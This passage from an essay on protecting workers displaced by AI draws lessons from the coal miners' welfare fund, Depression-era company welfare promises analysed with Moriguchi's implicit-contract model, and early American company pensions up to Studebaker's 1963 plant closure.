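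Displaced workers also benefited from the threat of a strike, even though they could no longer strike themselves. The workers who could strike were in the same union, knew the people who had lost work, and expected to be old, injured or redundant themselves one day. But this protection was limited, because a union answers mostly to members who are working and paying dues, and when money is short they have reasons to look after themselves first. The dockworkers, for example, shared out their surplus among men with full-time jobs.

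### When coal output fell

In the late 1950s the coal industry slumped. The number of union miners had fallen from 400,000 in 1945 to 200,000 in 1955 and would fall to 90,000. Mechanization had not reduced the fund's royalty, which stayed at 40 cents a ton, but the fund now collected it on fewer tons. It also ran ten hospitals, which had fewer and fewer members to fill them.

In 1960 the trustees tightened the rules. According to Southern Exposure, the fund withdrew the health cards of 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and of thousands of widows and other dependents, in a single day. The trustees also once cut monthly pensions by a quarter. In 1962 they put the hospitals up for sale, and a church body bought them for $8 million, nearly all of it from the federal government.

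The trustees were within their rights. The fund paid each year's benefits out of that year's income, and its annual report stated that "no vested interest in the Fund extends to any beneficiary", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). A miner could therefore rely on a benefit for years without having a legal claim to it.

So strike power did not protect displaced workers when they most needed it. The miners had as strong a union as any, yet when the fund's income fell, it dropped the long-term unemployed. Working miners fought some of the cuts with unofficial strikes in the 1960s, but the fund had given cards to people it could easily drop. Strikes also cost the fund money, because it collected a royalty on each ton of coal mined.

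The pension rules also hurt displaced miners, though less visibly. Joseph Assalone started in the Pennsylvania mines in 1926 and left in 1956 on a doctor's advice, with miner's asthma. He worked outside the industry until 1969, then applied for his pension. A 1953 rule required twenty years' service within the thirty years before the application. He had been out of mining for fourteen of those years, so he could not have qualified however long he had worked before. He asked instead for the $29,300 he calculated the companies had paid into the fund on coal he had mined. In *Assalone v. Carey* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both requests. The money had come from the companies, belonged to the trustees, and had never been his wages.

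That rule penalized finding other work, which a displacement scheme should encourage. A miner who took a factory job after a mine closed moved further from qualifying for a pension every year. Another rule required that a miner's last coal job be with a company that had signed the union agreement, so a miner who lost his job at a union mine and took one at a small non-union mine could lose his pension. The D.C. Circuit (1970) heard the case of a miner named Collins, whose application the fund had rejected on that ground, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kiser v. Carey* (1973) dealt with more such refusals.

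The fund had problems besides output. In 1971 a federal judge ordered new trustees after miners and widows sued over mismanagement. The union's president had kept between $14 million and $75 million of the fund's money in accounts that earned no interest, at a bank the union controlled. A 1974 contract promised retired miners health care for life but still fixed the companies' contributions. Medical costs rose, and production fell short of forecasts.

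In July 1977 the fund began charging members the first $250 of a hospital bill and 40 percent of most other care, up to $500 a family. About 90,000 miners struck for ten weeks. Southern Exposure suspects that the coal companies engineered the crisis to get rid of the fund. The U.S. Supreme Court attributes the crisis to broader benefits, more retirees, higher medical costs and lower coal production, an explanation that fits the earlier cuts better. Both accounts treat the fund's dependence on coal output as a weakness. *Further experience of the UMWA welfare and retirement fund*, a study of its finances, draws a similar lesson about programs that do not set money aside in advance.

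Competitors outside the agreement made things worse. In the 1970s some non-union mines told their workers that joining the union would mean supporting its 80,000 retirees, and raised wages by the amount the royalty would have cost. Companies left the agreement or left coal, and those that stayed had to pay for the retirees the others had abandoned, which gave them a reason to leave too. By 1990 the health plans had a deficit of about $110 million. In 1992 Congress responded by making companies that had signed earlier agreements pay, but in 1998 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that it could not make Eastern Enterprises, a former coal producer, do so.

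The industry's promise to its workers lasted because taxpayers took it over. Lorraine Lewis (2019), speaking for the trustees, testified to Congress about a bill that would set the yearly limit on federal transfers to the plans at $750 million. Congress guaranteed pensions and health care for more than 100,000 miners and family members in 2019, according to E&E News' *A battle victory for coal unions facing an energy war*.

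### A royalty on tokens

Several proposals for taxing AI resemble the coal royalty but use a different unit. AI companies charge business customers largely by the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a token tax to pay for a workforce fund. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed adding 10 percent to token bills and holding the money in a "lockbox" for displaced workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a levy of 3 percent of revenue from model use.

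A fixed charge per token copies the coal formula, but tokens are a much worse unit than tons. The AI company decides how its software splits text into tokens, so it could cut the count without changing the service. Token prices also change too fast for a fixed charge. The writer Dave Friedman, one of the critics Wossnig cites, says they have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A $1 tax on a million tokens that sell for $10 is a tenth of the price. After one such fall, the tokens would sell for five cents and the tax would be twenty times the price. A percentage of the bill, as in Weinberg's plan or the musicians' original deal, avoids this.

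Coal royalties fell while miners were losing their jobs, but spending on AI would probably rise while AI was displacing people, so a levy on AI use would bring in money when the need first appeared. However, a person displaced in one year may need support for five, and the levy's income would depend on what customers spent in each of those years. It would drop if the AI industry went through a slump, perhaps in the same recession that made new jobs hard to find. It could also drop if AI became cheap, even though displaced workers would still need support. A fund that spent each year's income as it arrived would face the choice that the coal trustees faced in 1960.

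A lockbox would not prevent that. The coal money was in an irrevocable trust, out of the companies' reach, but the trust didn't protect it from a shortfall or bad trustees. Building a reserve in good years would help, as would a law requiring the government to cover any shortage, which the miners eventually got.

The other lesson from coal is the risk of untaxed rivals. An insurer could avoid a token tax by switching to a foreign provider outside it or by running a downloaded model on its own computers. Countries that buy their AI from abroad have a harder problem. In Wossnig's simulation of an economy such as Britain's, the lasting profit from AI goes to a foreign owner as license fees. Taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing or tokens largely miss that profit, while a tax on the AI firm's sales in the country, or on the fees as they cross the border, reaches it. The result depends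 on the model's assumptions, including that this profit is about an eighth of national output. If it holds, a country could tax AI use and still collect little of the money that displacement creates.

Somebody would also have to decide what counts as AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favor using tax revenue to help groups harmed by AI, including displaced workers. But they find it difficult to say whether the developer, the company that uses the system or the owner of the data center should pay, or which activities count as AI. A ton of coal, the unit the coal trustees used, was easier to define.

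### Who could bargain

The miners, musicians and dockworkers could each withhold something the payers needed. The people who could stop production at an AI developer are its engineers and data center staff, who are not the ones losing work.

A union at a company that adopts AI could copy the dockworkers and trade its consent for guarantees. That would help the insurer's thirty clerks if they had a union, but most American office workers do not have one. It would not cover the clerks at the rival firm, the graduate or any freelancers.

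Writers, artists and others whose work trains AI models are in a position closer to the musicians', because they supply something the companies want and the companies' products compete with them. Faivre and Cen note that some creators are exploring new contracts, licensing and data unions, which would bargain over the use of their members' work. But creators are in a weaker position than the musicians were in 1942. The record companies' stockpile of discs lasted about a year, because the public wanted new songs. An AI company that has already trained on a writer's books keeps what it gained from them, so a refusal affects only future work. Even a successful data union would bargain only for creators, and not for workers such as claims clerks, who have no comparable work to withhold.

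Towns near data centers also have some leverage, since a data center needs land, water and a great deal of electricity. Ohio's utility regulator requires large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted power capacity for up to 12 years, so that other customers don't bear the cost of overbuilding. Residents have good reason to use their leverage to hold down their own bills.

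That leaves elected governments. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, with contributions from technology firms, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. But displaced workers would first have to get Congress's attention. The miners did so in 1946 by halting the country's coal production, but displaced workers would have to do it as voters, because they share no employer and, in many cases, no occupation.

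## Why companies kept or broke their promises in the Great Depression

Unlike the coal miners' fund, most company benefits of the 1920s had no signed agreement or union behind them. International Harvester, the farm-machinery maker, stated in its pension plan that the plan created no contract and gave no employee a right to a pension. Employees who sued over denied pensions or profit shares consistently lost, because judges regarded such benefits as gifts. Moriguchi (2003), in *Implicit Contracts, the Great Depression, and Institutional Change*, quotes the economist John R. Commons, who wrote that an employer's pledge "rested on the integrity of the company alone".

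Many employers kept such pledges anyway. Managers at Endicott Johnson, a shoe manufacturer, felt they could not drop their programs without violating the expectations they had created. Kodak, the film and camera company, used the same profit-sharing formula in good years and bad because its managers feared that workers would see any change as breaking a deal. Economists call such an arrangement an implicit contract, a promise that no court will enforce and that lasts only while keeping it is more profitable than breaking it. An employer repudiates the contract when it cuts, suspends or ends benefits it had led workers to expect. The Depression tested hundreds of these contracts at once, and some companies repudiated far more than others.

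### How a promise can hold without a court

In Moriguchi's model, a company expects to stay in business indefinitely, and each worker spends two periods there, first young and then old. A young worker can put effort into learning the company's particular machines and methods, which is a burden to the worker now but raises output later. To encourage this, the company offers secure employment, plus extra pay in the second period for workers who have become skilled and reliable. The company cannot make this offer an enforceable contract because no court could measure this kind of skill and reliability.

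By the second period the worker has learned the job, and the company can save money by withholding the extra pay. If the two sides dealt with each other only once, the worker would foresee this and not make the effort to learn. But the company keeps hiring, and new workers can see how it treats the old ones. If it cheats, they may work less hard, stop learning or join an outside union. The company would then lose output year after year, and the prospect of that loss can make it keep its word.

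A simplified version of the condition needs three quantities. G is the company's one-time gain from breaking the promise. L is the yearly loss that follows, starting next year. The third, δ (delta), is the weight the company gives to next year's money compared with this year's, somewhere between 0 and 1. A loss next year counts as δL, the same loss a year later as δ²L, and so on, and the whole series adds up to δL/(1 − δ). The company keeps its promise if

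G ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

Rearranging this gives the lowest weight at which keeping the promise still pays:

δ* = G/(G + L)

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by ending its benefits but would then lose $25 million a year through higher turnover and poorer work. Its threshold for δ is 100/125, or 0.8. If its δ is 0.9 in ordinary times, the future losses are worth $225 million and it keeps the promise. If a slump lowers δ to 0.7, the same losses are worth about $58 million and it breaks the promise, even with the same managers and workers.

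| Yearly loss L ($ million) | Weight on next year δ | Value of all future losses ($ million) | What the company does if G is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.9 | 225 | Keeps the promise |
| 25 | 0.7 | 58 | Breaks it |
| 5 | 0.9 | 45 | Breaks it |
| 5 | 0.96 | 120 | Keeps it |

δ depends on the interest rate and the company's chance of bankruptcy, and the chance of bankruptcy can change quickly. At 5 percent interest, a company that is certain to survive has a δ of about 0.95. If it sees a one-in-four chance of failing within the year, its δ drops to about 0.7.

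Moriguchi assumes that a depression works by lowering δ, but it probably lowers L as well. With a quarter of the labor force unemployed, as in 1933, a worker who feels cheated has little chance of finding another job and good reason to keep working hard. A generous promise is also harder to keep than a modest one, unless workers put in more effort in return. If the company in the example had promised twice as much, so that G was $200 million, its threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.89.

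A company can also make its own promise harder to break through what Moriguchi calls internal enforcement mechanisms. These include publishing the rules of each benefit, keeping proper service records, putting money aside in a fund and meeting regularly with elected employee representatives. All of these help workers to notice a breach or to act on it together. This can benefit the employer too, because workers have more reason to trust a company if they could easily catch it cheating.

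The model has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. If workers expect the company to cheat, they make no effort, the company has nothing to reward, and the arrangement fails even if the company would have kept its word. Moriguchi argues that after such a failure, both sides may prefer written contracts based on things an outsider can check, such as years of service or job grade.

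### From restraint to cuts

For about two years, the leading employers tried to keep their promises. They expected a short slump, and President Hoover's administration urged them not to cut wages. Companies stopped hiring, shortened hours to share the work, moved staff between departments and cut executives' salaries. International Harvester made more goods than it could sell in order to create work.

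By late 1931 industrial production was 30 percent below its 1929 level and banks were failing. Major employers announced wage cuts that fall. By 1933, Moriguchi writes, most of the leading providers of company welfare had broken their implicit contracts. They withdrew benefits and dismissed large numbers of workers, many of whom had accepted shorter hours on the understanding that they would keep their jobs.

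A 1934 survey of 233 workplaces by the National Industrial Conference Board, an employers' association, shows which programs went first.

| Program | Share discontinued |
|---|---|
| Employee stock ownership | 52% |
| Employee magazines | 49% |
| Paid vacations for wage earners | 43% |
| Profit sharing | 35% |
| Home purchase plans | 24% |
| Pension plans | 7% |
| Employee representation plans | 6% |
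| Group life insurance | 1% |

These figures understate the damage. The workplaces were very large, averaging more than 2,000 workers, and the survey did not count benefits that companies had reduced or suspended. A plan could also continue on paper while the company dismissed most of the people it covered. Workers laid off for longer than a set period, usually six or twelve months, lost their service records and the benefits that depended on them. Few received anything in exchange. Of 224 manufacturers that the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed in 1932, only 18 paid compensation for dismissal.

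Employers treated office staff better than wage earners, ending 43 percent of the paid vacation plans for wage earners but only 8.5 percent of those for salaried employees. This fits the model if managers thought salaried staff were harder to replace, but favoritism could also explain it.

Most workers couldn't tell whether their own company really needed to make the cuts, and the company had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Otherwise they might have accepted the cuts as bad luck, since they could see the slump for themselves. The company's case was harder to believe because office staff kept their benefits. Companies were also closing the employee magazines and suggestion systems they might have used to explain themselves. William Leiserson, a scholar of industrial relations, said in early 1933 that the Depression "had undone fifteen years or so of good personnel work", and he expected labor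 to turn to legislation.

### Fourteen companies compared

Moriguchi tested the theory using the history of 14 manufacturers from 1920 to 1940: Bethlehem Steel, DuPont, Endicott Johnson, Ford, General Electric, General Motors, Goodyear, IBM, International Harvester, Kodak, Procter & Gamble, Standard Oil of New Jersey, U.S. Steel and Western Electric. She chose prominent, wealthy welfare employers because she reasoned that if any company could keep its programs going through the Depression, these could.

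She ranked the companies on four measures, using annual reports, employee magazines, financial data and government election records:

- Enforcement combines the number of enforcement mechanisms a company had in 1929 with how long its main programs had been running.
- Severity is the fall in sales, profits and share price from peak to trough.
- Repudiation combines wage cuts, job cuts, the loss of benefits and the absence of relief for workers.
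- Change in labor relations depends on whether an outside union organized the company, how many employees voted against that union, and how detailed the first contracts were.

Most of the companies fall into three groups.

| Companies | Enforcement | Slump | Repudiation | Labor relations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, DuPont, Standard Oil of New Jersey, Kodak | Strong | Milder | Low | Little change, with national unions mostly kept out |
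| General Electric, International Harvester, Bethlehem Steel, Goodyear | Strong | Severe | Intermediate | National unions won, but many employees voted for a company-based union |
| General Motors, U.S. Steel, Ford | Weak | Severe | High | National unions won and signed detailed contracts |

Even "low" job losses could be substantial. Employment at Procter & Gamble fell by 28 percent, although the company had introduced an employment guarantee six years before the crash. Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for AT&T, fits none of the groups. It cut its workforce by 80 percent, but most of its employees supported a union confined to the company through the 1940s.

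Moriguchi also reports rank correlations, which run from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Later change in labor relations has a correlation of 0.87 with repudiation and 0.73 with severity. This is some evidence that workers were reacting to how their employer behaved and not only to how bad the slump was. The correlation between enforcement and repudiation is only −0.14.

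The figure of −0.14 is close to zero, but it could hide an effect of enforcement because it mixes companies under very different pressure. IBM had weak enforcement but kept its promises, because businesses and government offices went on renting its machines and its sales fell by less than 6 percent. International Harvester had the strongest enforcement of the 14 companies, but it lost about three-quarters of its sales and broke some of its promises.

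A better comparison is between companies that went through similar slumps. Holding severity constant in Moriguchi's published rankings changes the correlation between enforcement and repudiation from −0.14 to about −0.56. The correlation is about −0.86 among the eight companies with the worst slumps and close to zero among the other six, which makes sense if enforcement matters only when a company is strongly tempted to break its word. Severity is still the better predictor of repudiation, with a correlation of about 0.87 in the same rankings.

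The sample is too small to support much more than this. Moriguchi said in an earlier draft that it was too small to test for statistical significance, and she still calls the findings preliminary in the published version, *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach Their Implicit Contracts during the Great Depression?* (Moriguchi, 2005). One researcher ranked every company on every measure, with gaps in the data. Some of the link between severity and repudiation comes from the definition of repudiation, which includes job cuts, because a company that loses 70 percent of its sales will almost certainly cut jobs. Of the six companies that escaped the worst of the slump, only IBM and Endicott Johnson had relatively weak enforcement, and Moriguchi considers the data on them too incomplete to show what weak enforcement does in milder times. Cause could also run the other way, if companies set up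 employee magazines and benefit funds because they already intended to keep their promises.

The study shows that even leading companies behaved very differently from one another, in a pattern that fits the theory, but it cannot show how often ordinary employers kept their promises. Moriguchi thinks General Motors and U.S. Steel were more typical of large American companies than DuPont or Procter & Gamble were.

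### General Electric and General Motors

General Electric (GE) and General Motors (GM) are useful to compare because the Depression hurt them about equally and contemporaries regarded both as model employers.

| | General Electric | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in sales, 1929–33 | 67% | 71% |
| Fall in share price | 91% | 90% |
| Yearly welfare spending per employee, late 1920s | Over $100 | About $40 |
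| Fall in employment | 53% | 50% |
| Welfare spending during the slump | $10 million in 1931, $6 million in 1933 | Over $9 million in 1931, under $2 million a year on average in 1933–36 |

In the 1920s GE gave its workers many ways to check on the company. Its pension booklet had a table showing the pension a worker could expect for each level of pay and length of service, and the employee magazine printed the savings plan's accounts. Workers made more than 16,000 suggestions in a typical year, and GE adopted about 30 percent of them. Employee representatives attended the reviews to see that the awards were fair. GE set up its first employee representation plan in 1918. Management had the final say, but joint committees settled 43 percent of the 476 cases they handled between 1919 and 1925 in the employees' favor. By 1929 GE had also put more than $12 million into a pension trust, which helped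 it keep the pension plan unchanged through the Depression.

GM had no representation plan before 1933 and no employee magazine until 1930. Foremen dealt with complaints as they saw fit. GM offered blue-collar workers no pension or paid vacation. Its main benefit was the savings plan, and workers forfeited the payout if they lost their jobs. The plan was generous while the stock market rose. Savings from the early 1920s regularly earned returns of more than 300 percent.

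When the slump came, GE first discussed its plans with employee representatives. In 1930 it set up an unemployment fund that the company and the workers financed equally and ran jointly. After two years its sales had halved, but it still had about three-quarters of its workforce. In late 1931 it cut wages by 10 percent, breaking a pledge to President Hoover. It canceled paid vacations and suspended the 5 percent supplement for blue-collar workers but kept extra pay for salaried staff. By 1933 it had fewer than half as many employees as in 1929.

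GM moved faster and explained less. It laid off a quarter of its workers in the first year and half by the end of 1932, with little work sharing and no company-wide relief. In 1930 it quietly ended its stock subscription plan and dropped the guaranteed minimum payout from the savings plan. It suspended the savings plan in 1932, after employees withdrew $78 million, and reopened it a year later with its own contribution halved. Some workers lost the houses they were buying from the company. They also resented having no say in programs that managers could change whenever they liked.

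The two companies therefore eliminated about the same proportion of jobs. Enforcement had no visible effect on those cuts, though it may have affected benefits. GE restored the supplement in 1934 and vacations in 1935, and by the end of the decade it was spending more on company welfare than it had before the crash. GM ended its savings plan in 1935, which left group insurance as its only welfare program for blue-collar workers.

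Unions' experiences at GE and GM differed just as much. At GE's largest plant, in Schenectady, New York, the United Electrical workers' union beat the company's own works council by 5,111 votes to 4,033 in 1936, and GE then accepted the union voluntarily. Their first national contract, in 1938, was six pages long and largely restated a company booklet, and neither side used lawyers to write it. GM introduced representation plans in 1933 without asking workers to approve them. It also hired 14 detective agencies and spent more than $1 million on spying, strikebreaking and munitions between 1933 and 1936. In December 1936 workers occupied its plants in Flint, Michigan, and held them for six weeks, until the company recognized the United Automobile Workers. The contract that followed set out a grievance procedure in great detail.

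Moriguchi thinks enforcement explains part of the difference, but she also considers other explanations. GE's president, Gerard Swope, may have been more benevolent than GM's Alfred Sloan. GE's workers may also have had skills that were harder to replace. About a quarter of the production workers at each company were skilled, but making much of GE's heavy equipment depended on experience with the company's own products. If that is the reason, GE had a larger L to begin with, and it created its magazines and committees because it needed its workers' trust. This would still support the theory, but copying GE's committees would then do little for a company that does not need its workers.

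### A milder slump in Japan

Japan allows a comparison with a milder slump. Large Japanese employers had built similar programs in the 1920s, partly by studying American ones, and these also covered at most about a fifth of production workers. Industrial production fell by less than 10 percent between 1929 and 1931 and recovered by 1933.

Moriguchi finds that most leading Japanese employers kept their promises. When they had to reduce staff, they asked for volunteers and paid them to leave. Among dismissed workers who received an allowance, the average payment rose from 41 days' wages in 1929 to more than 182 in 1931, when the legal minimum was 14. Large companies spent a greater share of payroll on welfare in 1931 than in 1926, according to surveys, though the two surveys covered different companies.

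However, the share of dismissed workers who received any allowance fell from 72 to 60 percent. Large companies also reduced the cost of their promises by making fewer of them. They began to hire temporary workers who, unlike earlier recruits, had little chance of becoming permanent and could be dismissed without notice or payment. The companies described these workers as a buffer that protected the regular staff. An implicit contract can therefore survive a slump because the employer has shifted the risk to workers the contract doesn't cover.

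The comparison with Japan suggests that the depth of the American slump, rather than a flaw common to all company welfare, explains much of why American companies broke their promises. The comparison is imperfect, because Japan also differed from the United States in its laws, politics and unions.

### Did company welfare collapse?

Historians long described the 1930s as the end of American company welfare. Irving Bernstein argued in 1960 that government programs and industrial unions would have replaced it even without the Depression. Stuart Brandes found in 1976 that workers had never much appreciated it, and that three decades after the New Deal "only vestiges of welfare capitalism remained". David Brody agreed that it had failed, but thought it might have prevailed if the Depression had been less severe.

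Sanford Jacoby disputes that company welfare collapsed. In *Reckoning with Welfare Capitalism* (Jacoby, 1999), he grants that the Depression and the New Deal undermined much of what it had achieved. But he argues that Kodak, the retailer Sears and the parts manufacturer Thompson Products adapted it and carried it into the postwar decades, when other large nonunion companies took it up. In 1948 the average American employer spent 23 percent of its labor costs on benefits, while large welfare employers such as Kodak spent 45 percent. According to a review of *Modern Manors*, Jacoby's 1997 book on the three companies, they were large, had relatively low labor costs and enlightened owners, and were highly profitable even in the 1930s.

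The profits fit Moriguchi's theory, since a company that is making money has no sudden reason to discount the future. Sales at Kodak fell by a quarter, while those at Ford fell by nearly four-fifths. But Jacoby selected three companies that survived, so we cannot tell from them how common survival was. According to the management magazine strategy+business, they also kept unions out by matching or exceeding what unions offered, and in some cases by intimidating union supporters with help from the local police. Howard Gospel, a British scholar of labor management, thinks Jacoby sometimes makes the success of company welfare look more assured than it was (*Welfare Capitalism: A European and Comparative Perspective*, 1999).

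Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things. The economist David Fairris concluded that company welfare remained largely intact, and it does look that way if we count the pension and insurance plans that employers kept open. But employers had dismissed so many workers that it looks like a failure if we count the people who still received what they had expected, which is the relevant measure for a displaced worker. That measure supports the older historians' account of what happened to workers in 1932, while Jacoby's evidence supports his account of what happened to company welfare afterwards.

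The survivors' promises did not last forever either. Jacoby's other 1999 article, *Are career jobs headed for extinction?*, records that Kodak and IBM, which had never had a major layoff, dismissed thousands of white-collar employees during the restructuring of the 1980s and 1990s. Many of these cuts came while unemployment was low, so a general slump cannot explain them. The causes Jacoby lists include mergers, tougher competition and new information technology, which reduced the need for headquarters staff. In the model's terms, L had fallen, because the companies no longer needed as much from the people they had promised to keep. Jacoby also notes that nearly a third of the adult labor force still held long-term jobs in 1998, and that some companies were hiring almost as fast as they were laying people off.

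### What an AI company would lose by breaking a promise

Moriguchi studied companies and their own workers, so applying her theory to AI companies requires an inference. An insurer's displaced claims clerks never worked for the AI developer. They cannot punish a broken promise by working less hard or leaving, so any L the developer faces has to come from another source.

If those other sources amount to $5 million a year against a gain of $100 million, the threshold is about 0.95. That is also the δ of a company that faces a 5 percent interest rate and no risk of failure. Such a company would have no preference between keeping and breaking its promise, and any risk of failure would lead it to break the promise. G would probably also grow as AI displaced more people, because the company would save more by not paying them.

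The insurer that buys the AI system did employ the clerks, but once software handles the claims, it has less use for the loyalty of those who remain, much as Kodak had less use for its headquarters staff. It might still honor a promise of severance pay to reassure the employees it wants to keep.

One reply is that the public, regulators and the developer's own staff could supply the missing penalty. There is some historical support for this, since American employers in 1931 recognized that public opinion could compel them where the law did not, and Hoover's appeals probably helped to delay wage cuts for about two years. But even GE's pledge to the president himself lasted no longer than that, so public pressure did not prevent the cuts.

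Government can impose a much larger penalty. Suppose that breaking a promise raised the chance of a new tax costing a developer $100 million a year by 25 percentage points. The expected loss would be $25 million a year, the same as in the original example, and the threshold would return to 0.8. If the breach raised the chance by only 5 points, the threshold would go back to 0.95. The size of the increase depends on whether voters notice the breach, still care about it when a law is possible, and blame the company rather than the economy.

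Another weakness of this kind of penalty is that it can also fall on companies that kept their promises. When Congress banned company unions in 1935 as part of the New Deal, the law applied to DuPont and Standard Oil, which had largely kept their promises, as well as to GM. Companies that broke their promises therefore bore only part of the consequences of the public's anger. AI developers would face a similar problem if one company's breach led to a tax on all of them. But there are only a few leading developers, so each would bear a larger share of the cost than a typical manufacturer did and would have more reason to press the others to keep their promises.

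An AI developer's own staff come closest to the mechanism in Moriguchi's model, because the developer will need its engineers next year and rivals would gladly hire them. Engineers who joined partly for the company's stated mission might leave if it abandoned a well-known pledge to displaced workers. But workers in the 1930s were angry about broken promises made to them, and this pledge would be to other people. Employees who own shares would also gain if the company kept the money it had pledged, and the company could need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of their work.

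None of these groups can punish a breach they cannot see. A GE worker could look up the expected pension in a table. Anthropic's offer of "substantial financial backing" for its proposals names no amount, so the company could spend very little without anyone being able to show that it had broken its word. A pledge of a fixed percentage of revenue, paid on set dates and published, would be much easier to check. It would also be easy to turn into a contract with a public body that could sue for the money. The developer would then have to pay even when breaking the promise would be profitable.

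## Company pensions and the law that came after them

Congress did more to make pensions enforceable than it did for any other benefit that American employers promised voluntarily. An employer that promises a pension agrees to pay people an income after they stop working, in return for the work they do now. The promise is unusually easy to break because the employer gets the work decades before the last payment is due. By then the worker may have left, and the company may have failed.

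Three arrangements protect a worker's pension. Prefunding sets money aside in advance, out of the company's reach. A worker who has vested keeps a legal right to the pension even after leaving the job. An outside guarantor pays if the money runs out. A machinist hired at 30 might expect a pension at 65. If the company dismisses him at 50, before he has vested, he gets nothing, however full the fund is. If he has vested but the company goes bankrupt with the fund half full, he needs a guarantor to get the rest.

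### A gift the employer could withdraw

American Express, then a freight business, introduced the first American industrial pension in 1875, and the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad followed in 1880 (Weaver, 1987, *Support of the Elderly Before the Depression*). Fewer than a dozen such plans existed in 1900. By mid-1929 there were 440, and they were common in railroads, utilities, steel, oil and banking. Under a typical plan the company paid the whole cost, and a worker with 20 to 25 years' service could retire at 65. The average pension in 1927 was $605 a year, about a third of average industrial pay.

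Judges saw company pensions as gifts because workers paid nothing into them. The leading case concerned the Solvay Process Company, a manufacturer in Syracuse, New York, which set up a pension fund in January 1892 for some of its 2,000 to 3,000 employees. A worker named McNevin, hired in 1890, lost his job in April 1895 and sued for his share, which he put at $52.54. In *McNevin v. Solvay Process Co* (1898), the court ruled for the company. It reasoned that Solvay had promised a gift but not yet completed it, and that until Solvay paid the money out, its own rules decided who received any.

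Judges in other states applied the same doctrine for more than half a century. In the 1950s courts were still ruling that a worker had no right to a purely voluntary pension until the payments began. Judges also enforced plans that gave the employer complete discretion to withhold benefits a worker had already earned. Judges who applied the doctrine ignored the benefit to employers of workers staying for twenty years to qualify. Some later courts recognized this and treated the plan as an offer that a worker accepted by completing the required service, after which the company could no longer cancel that worker's pension. This did not help workers dismissed before they completed the service, even those in their nineteenth year.

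### What Latimer's survey showed

The most thorough study of the early plans is Murray Latimer's two-volume survey, *Industrial pension systems, in the United States and Canada* (1933). Latimer was an economist who later helped to draft the Social Security Act. Weaver draws on the survey to argue that private pensions were doing better than reformers admitted.

Industrial plans covered about 4 million workers in 1928. With union and public plans, the total came to 6.4 million, or 14 percent of the labor force. Only about 80,000 people were drawing an industrial pension, or one for every 50 workers covered. In New York State in 1929, private pensions supported 1.8 percent of people aged 65 and over, and public pensions supported 8.3 percent.

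The money set aside for company pensions grew tenfold during the 1920s, from $50 million to $500 million. Paying 80,000 pensioners an average of $605 a year cost about $48 million, so the funds could have supported the existing pensioners for roughly ten years. Divided among the 4 million workers covered, however, they came to $125 each, less than eleven weeks of the average pension. The companies did not need the full amount yet, because many of those workers were young or would leave before qualifying. Still, a fund that could pay its current pensioners might have little set aside for a worker aged 45.

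Most of the early plans gave workers no defined right to future payments. Weaver, writing for a conference on privatizing social welfare, grants this but says the problem was shrinking. Newer plans increasingly took contributions from workers and let them keep what they had paid in, and insurance companies backed most plans adopted in the 1920s. Few plans had failed, and even failing companies usually went on paying pensioners. That fits the 1934 survey of large workplaces, in which employers had discontinued only 7 percent of their pension plans.

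The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a plan with one pensioner for every 50 workers has hardly begun to pay what it owes. The Depression soon strained the oldest plans, and the railroads' pension plans ran so short of money that the federal government took them over. Trade union plans, which mostly paid pensions out of current members' dues, were in worse shape, and a New York commission reported in 1930 that they would probably not last.

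Weaver's argument about the remedy is stronger. She argues that if reformers had cared mainly about whether pension plans could pay, they could have asked the government to make companies insure their plans or meet minimum funding standards. That would have been a much smaller step than Social Security, but it would have done nothing for the large majority of workers who had no pension plan. Congress eventually imposed such requirements, but only in 1974, and it kept Social Security as well.

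### The closing of Studebaker's South Bend plant

On December 9, 1963, Studebaker announced that it would stop making cars in South Bend, Indiana. More than 7,000 people lost their jobs. Their pension plan, which the company had negotiated with the United Auto Workers (UAW), covered about 11,000 workers and retirees and did not have enough money for all of them. Its rules ranked them for payment by age and length of service.

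| Group | Approximate number | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Retired, or aged 60 and over with at least 10 years' service | 3,600 | Their full pension |
| Aged 40 to 59 with at least 10 years' service | 4,000 | About 15 percent of the value of their pension |
| Everyone else | 2,900 | Nothing |

Many in the middle group had worked there for decades, according to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal agency that now insures pensions. About a third of the autoworkers lost none of their vested pensions and more than a quarter lost everything, but retellings often leave out these differences. Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey, for example, wrote in a 2018 federal appeals opinion that more than 11,000 autoworkers lost 85 percent of their vested pensions.

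Studebaker's pension shortfall went back to the plan's first day, in 1950, and not to any raid on the fund or skipped payments. The company and the union had given workers credit for years they had already served. Without that credit, a man of 60 would have retired on almost nothing. But nobody had saved any money for those years, so the plan began with a large debt. Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana put the debt at close to $25 million when he opened the Senate Special Committee on Aging's South Bend hearing, *Unemployment Among Older Workers* (1971).

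The plan would have paid off the debt in 30 years, by 1980, but the plant closed after 13. A debt paid in equal installments, like a mortgage, shrinks slowly at first because most of each early payment is interest. At 4 percent interest, a company paying off $25 million on this schedule still owes more than $17 million after 13 years. Studebaker and the union also raised pensions several times, and each increase that applied to past years of work added a new debt.

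The workers could not collect the difference from Studebaker either, because the plan, like most at the time, limited claims to the money in the fund. The company itself survived, making cars in Canada until 1966 and keeping its other businesses. Hartke, who sponsored a bill to insure pensions, told the hearing that management should not take all the blame for such failures. The union also had an interest in slow funding, which left more room for higher benefits and pay.

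### What the 1974 act required

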